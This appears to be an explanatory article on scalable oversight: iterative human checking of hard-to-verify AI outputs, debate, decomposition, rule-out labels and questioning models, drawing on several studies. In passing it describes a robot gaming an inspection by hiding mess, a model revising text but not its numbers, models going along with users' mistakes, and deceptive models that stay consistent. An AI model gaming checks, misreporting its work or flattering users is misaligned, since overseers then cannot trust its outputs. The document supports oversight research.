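# Iterative Human Feedback for Evaluating AI Outputs That Are Hard to Check

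## What the loop is and when it is needed

Iterative human feedback is a method in which a person, the evaluator, judges an AI system's output in rounds. The evaluator picks a claim, works out what else should be true if the claim is true, tests that, and uses the result to choose the next test. The method suits hard-to-check outputs, meaning answers whose correctness the evaluator cannot establish directly with the time, knowledge and access she has. It belongs to scalable oversight, the research field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks where the systems know or can do more than their supervisors.

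Outputs are hard to check for different reasons. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), point to technical material such as machine code, complex objects such as a folded protein, and actions with delayed effects, such as introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. Expert checking can also cost too much. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a language model that answers yes or no for each of a set of laws. An expert could verify the answers by reading the documents carefully, but the cost makes little sense for a single training label. There can also be too much output to review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), expect volume to overwhelm reviewers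 long before the work exceeds what an expert could understand.

Evaluators don't need repeated rounds of feedback when a program can score the result, as in a game of Go. The loop is for the many tasks where the evaluator cannot check the whole answer but can check something that depends on it.

### Why one rating is not enough

The usual way to collect feedback is to show someone a finished answer and ask for a rating, which works for many tasks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether people can demonstrate them or judge the results. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge the result when they see it. In a third group, they cannot judge an answer even when it is explained, because the flaw is too subtle for them to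 notice. A single rating is unreliable for tasks in this third group.

Suppose (the numbers are made up) that an evaluator approves 90% of correct answers and also 90% of wrong answers that read well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

odds after approval = odds before × (approval rate for correct answers ÷ approval rate for wrong answers)

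The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so if she gave the answer a 70% chance of being correct before she read it, she should still give it 70% afterwards, however persuaded she feels. Adding more raters won't help if they share her blind spot, because averaging removes random errors but not shared ones. By contrast, if correct answers pass a test 95% of the time and wrong ones pass it half the time, one pass multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 1.9 and raises her estimate from 70% to about 82%.

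Asking the model to explain its answer helps less than one would hope. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, distinguish a plausible explanation from a faithful one, which describes how the model produced the answer. A model's written reasoning can read well and still omit the factors that biased the result. Zhang et al. therefore want the user to check the content of the explanation, by testing whether the claim's consequences hold or whether a derivation that supports it is valid.

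Mistaken ratings do more damage once developers train on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the system is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), with raters comparing clips one to two seconds long. The raters only had to recognise good behaviour. When raters cannot recognise it, training rewards whatever they approve of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The goal is an office that the user would still be happy with after inspecting it closely for a few hours, but there is only time during training for a quicker check, such as whether the user seems happy on walking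 in, and a robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under the rug.

### The five steps

The loop replaces the single rating with a sequence of small tests.

1. State a claim. The evaluator writes down one statement, taken from the output or implied by it, that is either true or false.
2. Derive a prediction. She works out something that should hold if the claim is true, that might well not hold if the claim is false, and that lies within her reach.
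3. Test the prediction against something other than the model's word: a source document, a calculation, a measurement, a fresh run of the system.
4. Record the result, along with what she tested and what she left alone.
5. Choose the next test in the light of the record, or stop.

One pass through these steps is a round. The test in the middle counts as a check only if a false claim has some chance of failing it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser whose model produces a schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The schedule must meet J requirements about speakers and rooms. If the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. This bound is small for a long schedule, but the organiser knows it, and nothing the model writes can lower it. Asking the model how it avoided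 double bookings may tell the organiser where to look next, but the answer is not evidence that the schedule is sound, because a model with a faulty schedule could answer just as convincingly.

The claim has to stay the same while the evaluator tests it. If the model revises its answer after a failed check, the revised answer is a new claim, and the checks passed earlier still count only for the parts that did not change.

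The evaluator also needs a rule for when to stop, preferably one she sets before she starts, so that she doesn't just stop when the answer looks best. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, she accepts the claim once the evidence from passed checks crosses a threshold, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or if she runs out of rounds. She can still accept a false claim (false acceptance) or, perhaps because she misread a source, reject a true one (false rejection).

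### Three rounds with a pharmacist

In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist receives a forty-page report about a drug, written by a model. The report recommends half the usual dose for patients with moderately reduced kidney function. It contains a table of 24 existing doses, a list of cited papers and a statistical analysis that pools three trials. The pharmacist can look up the doses and read the papers, but she can't redo the statistics because she has neither the patient-level data nor the training.

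She first checks whether the table copies the official product information correctly. She looks up six rows at random and finds that all six match it. In her note, she records this result and that 18 rows remain unchecked, and explains that a sample of six would miss a single wrong row three times in four. She also writes that the table covers existing doses and does not support the new recommendation, which she turns to next.

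In the second round, the pharmacist checks the claim that three trials support the half dose in patients with moderately reduced kidney function. If the claim is true, each trial must have enrolled such patients. Someone from outside the field might have confirmed that the papers exist and contain the quoted figures, and found no problem. The pharmacist reads the exclusion criteria, because she knows that drug trials often leave out people with poor kidney function. Two of the trials enrolled these patients but the largest did not, so the claim is false. When she points this out, the model returns a revised report that drops the largest trial but keeps the recommendation.

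In the third round, she still cannot recompute the revised analysis, but she can predict how wide its confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that the data leave plausible) should be. The trials had 410, 385 and 1,205 patients, and the revision dropped the largest, which removed about 60% of the data. The width of a confidence interval varies with one over the square root of the number of patients, so if the trials were otherwise similar, the new interval should be about 1.6 times as wide as the old one. In the revised report, it is identical to two decimal places. Most likely, the model changed the text but not the numbers. She stops, refuses the recommendation and sends the analysis to a statistician.

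She has shown that the report gives no good reason for the half dose, which is enough to refuse, though she has not shown that the dose is wrong. If the interval had widened as predicted, she still could not have vouched for the statistics, because she would have known only that one symptom of a faulty analysis was absent.

### What the evaluator knows and what she can see

The pharmacist's predictions came from her domain knowledge, but she could test only the ones she had the sources to check. She would have had no reason to open the papers' exclusion criteria if she hadn't known pharmacology, and she couldn't have settled her suspicion from the report alone.

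Most evaluators have only partial access to what bears on the judgement. They may see the outputs but not the training data or the model's internal states. Zhang and colleagues assume that the evaluator can't see the internals at all. The evaluator also doesn't need to read all the material she does have. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. A person might break that question into pieces that each depend on a small part of the document, without ever reading the whole document.

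This works only if the part she sees is genuine. Irving and colleagues note that when a system reveals fragments of a webpage or a huge image to a human judge, the procedure depends on the fragments being impossible to fake. It also matters who picks the fragment. The six matching rows would be much weaker evidence if the model had suggested them instead of the pharmacist drawing them at random.

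### Judging an answer and judging a system

All three rounds concerned one report. An evaluator may instead want to know whether the system that wrote it behaves a certain way whenever a certain condition holds. For example, the pharmacist might suspect that when few trials cover a group of patients, the system cites trials that excluded them. She couldn't find out by rereading the one report. She would have to request reports on other drugs, some with many trials on the relevant patients and some with hardly any, and compare how often the system cites trials that excluded those patients.

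A claim about behaviour covers cases that nobody has tried. One counterexample refutes a claim that something happens whenever a condition holds, while a run of passed tests only limits how common exceptions can be. The evaluator can also create her own evidence by choosing the inputs, which she cannot do with a finished answer.

It is easy to mistake consistent advice for correct advice. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) imagine people without medical training trying to get sound medical advice from a model. These people accept only what the model says consistently, with reasonable-sounding evidence, across many differently worded prompts. Bowman and colleagues note that this might not always succeed. A model that has absorbed debunked research could repeat the same mistake every time, so the evaluator still needs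 to check the advice itself.

### Where the idea comes from

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described scalable oversight as a problem of limited human time, because nobody could carefully inspect every training example. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were defining it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The pharmacist faces both difficulties, since she only had time to check six rows and skipped the statistics because she didn't know how to check them.

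Most of the methods used in the loop come from three 2018 proposals. In debate, introduced by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems make short competing statements and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. For example, if one system recommends a holiday in Bali and the other objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, the judge can focus on the narrower question of whether it will. In their paper on amplifying weak experts, Christiano and colleagues have a person split a question into subquestions, give these to copies of the current AI system and combine the answers. The system then learns from the combined answers, and the process repeats with the improved system as the assistant. Leike and colleagues train AI assistants on narrow tasks to help people evaluate a harder one. For a model that writes fantasy novels, the assistants might summarise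 the plot and check the grammar. The method depends on the assumption that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it.

All three aim to produce a training signal. Zhang and colleagues instead consider a person who has one finished answer and must decide whether to accept it. They borrow from interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust.

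In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to practise oversight. She observed that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had absorbed a great deal about illness but tended to write like a random internet user. Sandwiching places a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to reach the more capable group's judgements without that group's help. In the version that Bowman and colleagues describe, the experts only score the result at the end, so researchers can find out whether an oversight procedure worked. The hope, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), is that techniques that succeed in such settings will also succeed where no expert exists. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a frontier laboratory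 using scalable oversight protocols in production.

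## Splitting an answer into parts the evaluator can check

Most long answers contain some claims the evaluator can check and some they can't. The pharmacist could check the doses and the papers herself, but not the statistics. To split an answer, the evaluator lists its separate claims and, for each one, asks who or what would catch the error if it were false.

### Four classes of claim

Claims fall into four classes, according to the best check available:

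- Mechanical check: a program can settle the claim, for example by recomputing a total or running a proof checker.
- Fixed records: the evaluator can compare the claim with a document or data set that the model cannot alter.
- Specialist: the evaluator could not find an error herself, but someone with the right training could.
- No available check: nobody within reach has both the knowledge and the access.

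It makes sense to try them in this order, because the first two take the least work and require the least judgement. A claim's class depends on the evaluator's situation as well as on the claim itself. The pharmacist needed a specialist to check the trial statistics, and even a statistician couldn't have checked them without the patient-level data.

All four classes appear in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a set of papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The 722 manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

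Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Lean lets an author skip a step by writing the placeholder "sorry", so a reader can start by searching for that word. Quartz reported that it didn't appear in ten earlier proofs that OpenAI released in August.

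Lean verifies a theorem as someone has written it in code, but it takes a specialist to check that this is the same theorem as the one in the paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the mismatch is probably not fatal, but the Lean proof cannot be counted as a check of the paper's argument.

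An evaluator can check the claim that a problem was unsolved against fixed records. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They had relied on a website that listed the problems as open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. When a search finds no earlier proof, how strongly that supports a claim of novelty depends on how thorough the search was.

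The proofs without a Lean version need specialists, who are scarce. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Even the right specialist can't follow some papers. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, which moved that proof from the third class to the fourth for him.

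A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others. A sign error had broken the central argument of one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. The evaluator's list should therefore record which claims depend on which others. If she gave each of the three papers a 5% chance of being wrong and treated them as independent, she would put the chance that all three were wrong at 1 in 8,000. Since two of them depended on the first, the real chance was much closer to 5%.

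Outsiders cannot yet check other claims about the release. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single AI agent had produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt, but it released neither the model nor the prompts, which anyone would need to test this. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can replicate the results. The claim may well be true, but the evaluator should record it as untested no matter how many of the proofs pass in Lean, because a valid proof doesn't show how many attempts went into it.

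### Splitting an argument into steps

Some answers are a single argument that is too long or difficult for the evaluator to judge at once. She can split the argument into steps, much as Christiano and colleagues split questions into subquestions, and combine the verdicts on the steps. This works only if the steps together imply the answer, so she has to add that implication to her list of claims to check. She does not need to check every step, and the number she needs depends on how much risk of error she can accept.

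In 2020, William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought ran an early test of whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then built a case for it from subclaims and supporting quotations. A second expert added quotations to undermine the case. Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. No judge saw the whole review. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

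Judges did no better than chance when they saw only the main claim. With the full two-level arguments, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Nearly all the claims it accepted were therefore true, but it rejected more than half of the true claims. Requiring every step to pass makes the procedure more likely to reject both true and false claims. If judges wrongly fail a sound step one time in ten, an argument with four sound steps passes only 0.9⁴ of the time, or 66%.

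These figures overstate how well the method works. Judges' estimates for the same step varied widely, so the researchers had to choose how to combine them and where to set the pass mark, and they made these choices after seeing the data. The best result came from using roughly the most sceptical judge's estimate for each step. Under another reasonable setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, not much better than the 49% of all claims that were true. Accepting one of 25 false claims is also compatible with an underlying false-acceptance rate of up to about 20%, even before allowing for the choice of settings.

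In one case, judges accepted the false claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements, that its reception was politically charged and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was pleased about the spread of the film's artistic take on history, and judges missed this gap between the subclaims and the conclusion. The second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing. Ought found overlooked gaps of this kind behind eight of the false acceptances it analyzed more closely.

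Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, since one was a college graduate. But the clues were spread across the review and would not fit into a short quotation, so each judge was being reasonable given the fragment they saw.

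Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, faced the same problem at a much larger scale. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. A fixed rule cut each book into passages, the model summarised each passage, and then it summarised the summaries until one remained. At each stage, human raters compared summaries only with the text the model had been given, so nobody had to read a novel to provide feedback. The researchers estimated that collecting the data without decomposition would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

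To test whether good steps had produced good summaries of whole books, they took forty popular books published in 2020 and paid two people to read each one and rate its summaries out of 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries from any single stage, because mistakes from the lowest stage were carried upwards and later stages added new ones.

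One of those mistakes would have been hard for a rater to catch. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage". A rater who compared the summary with the passage could reasonably have approved it. Wu and colleagues also describe resentment that builds slowly between characters. It is a main theme of the book, but each detail is too small to survive into a chapter summary, so the final summary can leave it out even when every step is acceptable.

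The tree of summaries made some errors easier to trace. If the final summary stated an isolated fact, a person could follow it down through the levels to the original passage and check it there, rather than against the whole book. This method doesn't help with facts that the summary omits.

### What later work found about decomposition

Since then, researchers have mostly studied decomposition by having a language model, instead of a human judge, compare claims with documents. Their results are stronger evidence about splitting than about human evaluators, and have lowered expectations for it. *MiniCheck* (2024) split each claim into two to four "atomic" facts and found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy and mixed results for smaller fact-checkers, at two to four times the cost. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the fact-checkers it tested did not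 perform best with the finest split.

One reason is that a small claim can lose the context that made it true or false. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) treats this as the main risk of splitting. In the pharmacist's case, "the dose should be halved" becomes a different claim without "in patients with moderately reduced kidney function". Splits can also be too coarse. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that accepted unsplit statements on evidence for only some of their parts.

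Clumsy splitting seems to matter less than the evidence that comes with each part, though. In *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking long answers to veterinary questions, a manual check of 120 splits found problems in 11, mostly minor. Five slightly changed the original meaning. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested splitting on real claims for which people had marked the evidence relevant to each subclaim. Splitting brought large gains when every subclaim came with its own evidence and the verdicts on the subclaims were reliable. Without those conditions, it could make the final verdict worse.

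A part of an answer is worth separating when the evaluator can name the evidence that would settle it. She should write the part so that it makes sense alone, including any conditions it depends on. Last, she should look at all the parts together and judge the step that combines them. This method doesn't help when an argument is flawed but nobody can locate the flaw in any one step.

### When each specialist can only rule out one option

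Decomposition relies on having someone who can judge whether each part is right. On a question that crosses several fields, each expert may only be able to say that the answer lies outside their own field. A cardiologist, for example, may be confident that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama work out how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

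The method requires multiple-choice questions with K options, where each option falls in a different specialist's field. For each question, the organiser picks one specialist at random and asks whether the option in her field is correct. If she says yes, the organiser knows the answer. If she says no, the organiser can rule out that option and check whether the model chose it.

Let p be the share of ruled-out options that match the model's answer. A model that answers correctly can never match, because the specialist has ruled out a wrong option. When the model is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and since the draw was uniform, the ruled-out option is that same one with probability 1/(K − 1). So p = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (K − 1), which rearranges to:

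accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × p

Yin and colleagues write the formula as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option. Substituting q = 1 − p gives the same result.

Suppose a specialist has ruled out one option on each of 1,000 four-option questions. If the model's answer matches the ruled-out option on 60 of them, p is 0.06 and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.06, or 82%. This estimate doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer to any of the questions.

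The estimate is less precise than one from full labels, which give the correct answer to every question. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is:

rule-outs: 3 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) = 2.3 percentage points

full labels: √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 1,000) = 1.2 percentage points

The factor of 3 arises because each match lowers the estimate three times as much as one wrong answer would with full labels. To equal the precision of full labels, the organiser needs 1 + (K − 2) ÷ accuracy rule-outs for each full label, or about 3.4 here. This ratio rises steeply with more options and a weaker model, reaching 71 for 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

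In practice the organiser would do somewhat better, because some specialists will confirm an answer instead of ruling one out. With four options, a random specialist covers the right answer a quarter of the time, so collecting 1,000 rule-outs takes about 1,333 questions and also yields about 333 correct answers. Weighting the two estimates by their precision, as the authors recommend, reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points.

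All of this depends on the uniform draw. If specialists could choose which option to rule out, many would pick the most obviously wrong one, which a competent model rarely chooses. The table shows what would happen to a model with a true accuracy of 82%, which gets 180 of 1,000 questions wrong. In the second and third rows, the model never picks the obviously wrong option. In the last row, whenever it is wrong, it picks the most tempting wrong option.

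| How specialists choose the option to rule out | Expected matches | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly among the wrong options | 60 | 82% |
| The obviously wrong one half the time, otherwise uniformly | 30 | 91% |
| Always the obviously wrong one | 0 | 100% |
| Always the most tempting wrong one | 180 | 46% |

Asking more questions doesn't fix this, since it only makes the wrong figure more precise. In the third row the standard error is zero, so the organiser would report perfect accuracy with no uncertainty. For the same reason, Yin and colleagues warn against asking raters for the most plausible wrong option. They avoid the problem by choosing the option in their yes-or-no question at random.

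It does not protect against specialists' mistakes. If they wrongly say no to 5% of the questions whose answer is in their field, regardless of what the model answered, some of the model's correct answers will count as matches. In the four-option example, the estimate falls from 82% to about 78%.

The published experiments can't show how often real specialists make such mistakes, because the researchers generated the rule-outs from questions whose answers they already knew. The experiments do confirm that the formula works, but its estimates are noisy. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, 300 rule-outs gave an average estimate of 77%, against 78% from the full set of labels. The standard deviation was about 8 points, compared with 2.4 for 300 full labels.

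The method measures a system over many questions and is of little use for checking a single answer. If the specialist rules out the option the model chose, the answer is wrong. If she rules out a different option on a four-option question, an answer that had an 82% chance of being right now has an 87% chance.

The questions must also have a fixed list of options, which a request for a forty-page report or a mathematical proof does not. Some open-ended problems can be put into that form. For example, when a large software service fails and nobody knows why, each team can often say whether the fault lies in its own component, and evaluators can use those answers to score a model that names the component at fault.

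## Questioning one model over several rounds

An evaluator who has no specialist to ask and no records to search can still question the model that gave the answer. Researchers call this consultancy. A single model generates arguments for one answer, and the evaluator can ask it anything before deciding. Consultancy takes few resources and needs no second model, so more elaborate methods have to do better to justify the extra resources they use. Its weakness is that most of what the evaluator learns comes from the model she is trying to judge.

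### What the questions can reveal

The participants in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment kept notes on which tactics worked. Many asked the model for specific facts and definitions before asking it for an answer. One wrote that this helped them avoid getting "primed into believing false answers". It also gave them material for their own reasoning.

Others cross-examined the model by asking about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between so that it couldn't see its earlier replies. If the model accepts two options that can't both be right, at least one reply is false. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, later taught the same tactics to their own participants and warned them that a model tends not to contradict itself within a conversation. Without a reset, a second reply may agree with the first only because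 the model can see the first.

Rephrasing the question works on the same principle, since a correct answer should stay the same when the wording changes. The wording should be neutral, because a model that changes its answer when the evaluator objects may just be agreeing with them. Participants in a 2022 study found that the model would correct its reasoning when they pointed out an error, but would also go along with their misunderstandings.

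Asking a model to show its working one step at a time can show where a calculation goes wrong. Participants came to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Those weaknesses are from a 2022 model, so an evaluator would have to find out where a current one fails.

In a reading task, participants asked the model to quote the passage that supported its answer, then looked for the quotation in the text. Even when the model only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for. This was the only tactic that checked the model's answers against something other than its own statements.

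The rest can mainly reveal contradictions, which are more informative than agreement. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model is right 75% of the time, and that under cross-examination it stands by 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If it contradicts itself, the odds that its answer is correct fall by a factor of eight (0.05 ÷ 0.40), and the probability drops from 75% to 27%. If it stays consistent, the probability rises only to 83%. If the model were more consistent and stood by 90% of its wrong answers, passing the same test would raise the probability only to 76%.

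### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could get better answers from an unreliable model than it gave when asked directly. They hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Five answered four-option exam questions from MMLU, which covers high-school to professional subjects. The other five answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find things in it.

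The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained with RLHF to be helpful. Each person answered 100 questions with its help and then a different 100 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
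| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tasks, a person with the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result alone, and far higher than people did without help. Participants' average confidence on MMLU also rose, from 54% to 80%, but was sometimes unjustified. When the researchers combined the four participants' votes on the exam questions, about 16 of the 84 answers that reached the maximum confidence of 99% were wrong. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little to challenge them and could not look them up.

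The accuracy figures leave out one person from each group. These two had scored 84% and 89% alone, well above the model, and the experiment was designed for people who knew less than the model. That is a fair reason to exclude them, but excluding them removes the cases in which the model was least likely to help and leaves only four people per task.

Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. An evaluator facing a hard-to-check output gets no such feedback. The feedback may not have mattered much, since accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

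### Did the questioning produce the gain?

Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, accepting its answers without independent grounds. A person who defers only when she has no idea can outscore the model and improve on her own unaided score without ever catching the model in a mistake.

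Some arithmetic shows how far this could go. Let k be the share of questions a person knows and m the model's accuracy on the others. Then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m

People alone scored 57.2% on MMLU. If they knew a fraction k of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, then k + (1 − k) ÷ 4 = 0.572, so k is about 43%. If the model's accuracy m on the questions they didn't know matches its overall accuracy, m is 57.2%. The formula k + (1 − k) × m then gives 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 75.6%, for people using the model. Participants using the model scored 75.4%.

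This close match rests on doubtful assumptions. A model probably does worse than its average on questions that people also find hard, and people don't always know which of their answers are guesses. Both problems would lower the score people could reach by deferring to the model, so more of the gain would have to come from questioning it. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, nearly five points below the real result. Participants could search the story there, which may explain the difference. Deference could therefore have produced most of the gain on exam questions, but we can't tell from the totals whether it did.

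For more direct evidence, Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the 2022 conversations. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the correct answer and 5.6 when they didn't. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both data sets, people who sent more than one message were significantly less likely to be correct. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

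Hard questions may prompt longer conversations, and people get hard questions wrong more often anyway, so we can't conclude that questioning made people less accurate. Recchia and colleagues report no adjustment for difficulty. In the made-up example below, longer conversations raise accuracy by ten points on both easy and hard questions, but most long conversations are about hard questions.

| | Short conversations | Long conversations |
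|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 68 of 80 correct (85%) | 19 of 20 correct (95%) |
| Hard questions | 9 of 20 correct (45%) | 44 of 80 correct (55%) |
| All questions | 77 of 100 correct (77%) | 63 of 100 correct (63%) |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would think that longer questioning cost 14 points.

All the participants in a group worked on the same questions, so researchers could use the existing data for a better test by comparing long and short conversations about the same question. This would hold difficulty fixed, but the person who asked less might still have already known the answer. To settle the question, researchers would need to assign the number of rounds at random. We would expect the current pattern if people deferred to the model, but also if they questioned it skilfully and spent longest on the hardest questions.

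The choice between these explanations matters because deferring helps less as models improve. According to the formula, a person who defers when she doesn't know the answer beats the model by k × (1 − m). With k at 43%, her advantage is 18 points over the 2022 model but only 2 points over a model that is right 95% of the time. If the better model already knows everything she knows, her advantage is zero.

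### Questioning without prior knowledge

Recchia and colleagues designed their first study to remove the participants' advantage. They chose contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, because few people would know the answers. Each of the 192 participants, recruited online, answered one two-option question from each field. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it beforehand. (The paper is inconsistent about which OpenAI model this was, but its description of the chat interface names GPT-3.5.)

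The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and asked them not to look anything up. Participants first estimated how likely each option was. They then questioned the model and gave a final estimate, spending about seven minutes on each question.

Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. But they would have scored 75% if they had accepted every answer the model had given beforehand. Half the participants had first read arguments for both options, as in a one-round debate. Those who only questioned the model did slightly worse, at 69%.

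The questioning did correct some errors. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. Of these 72, 40 had drawn out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20 cases, the model gave the right answer this time. Most of the others were slips or lucky guesses. Questioning therefore recognisably succeeded on about one in five of the model's errors.

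Participants corrected 72 of the model's errors, but their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also gave wrong answers to roughly 103 of the 576 questions the model had got right. The difference accounts for the four points they lost.

Still, the conversations gave participants some information about whether the model was right. On average, they multiplied their odds on its original answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. Learning the answer of a source that is right 75% of the time justifies multiplying the odds by 3, so questioning seems to have moved participants in the right direction in both cases, but not far enough to outweigh the correct answers they rejected.

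Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus had no detectable effect, so lack of effort may not explain the result. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work on later models, which may be consistent even when wrong or deceptive.

### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

The participants had nothing outside the conversation to test the model against. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people internet access and much more time. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to work through 48 two-option questions in law, surgery and Lojban translation over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each option, read an answer written by GPT-4 and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. The model's answers were again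 right 75% of the time. Participants could not question the model this time, so the study tests only how people check an answer they have seen.

They scored 74%, no better than accepting every answer. Half of them also received a list of research questions that the model had written to help people test its answer, and that half scored 73%. Experts thought that only about 40% of those questions were likely to help a non-expert, so the result is better evidence about poor guidance than about guidance in general. A separate group of ten people, who searched the web but never saw the model's answers, also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. People who saw the answers of a fairly accurate model did no better on average than people who didn't, though ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

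More worryingly, participants' confidence in the model's answer was higher after 20 minutes of searching than just after they read it, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers. It also appeared in the second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for almost every question they got right.

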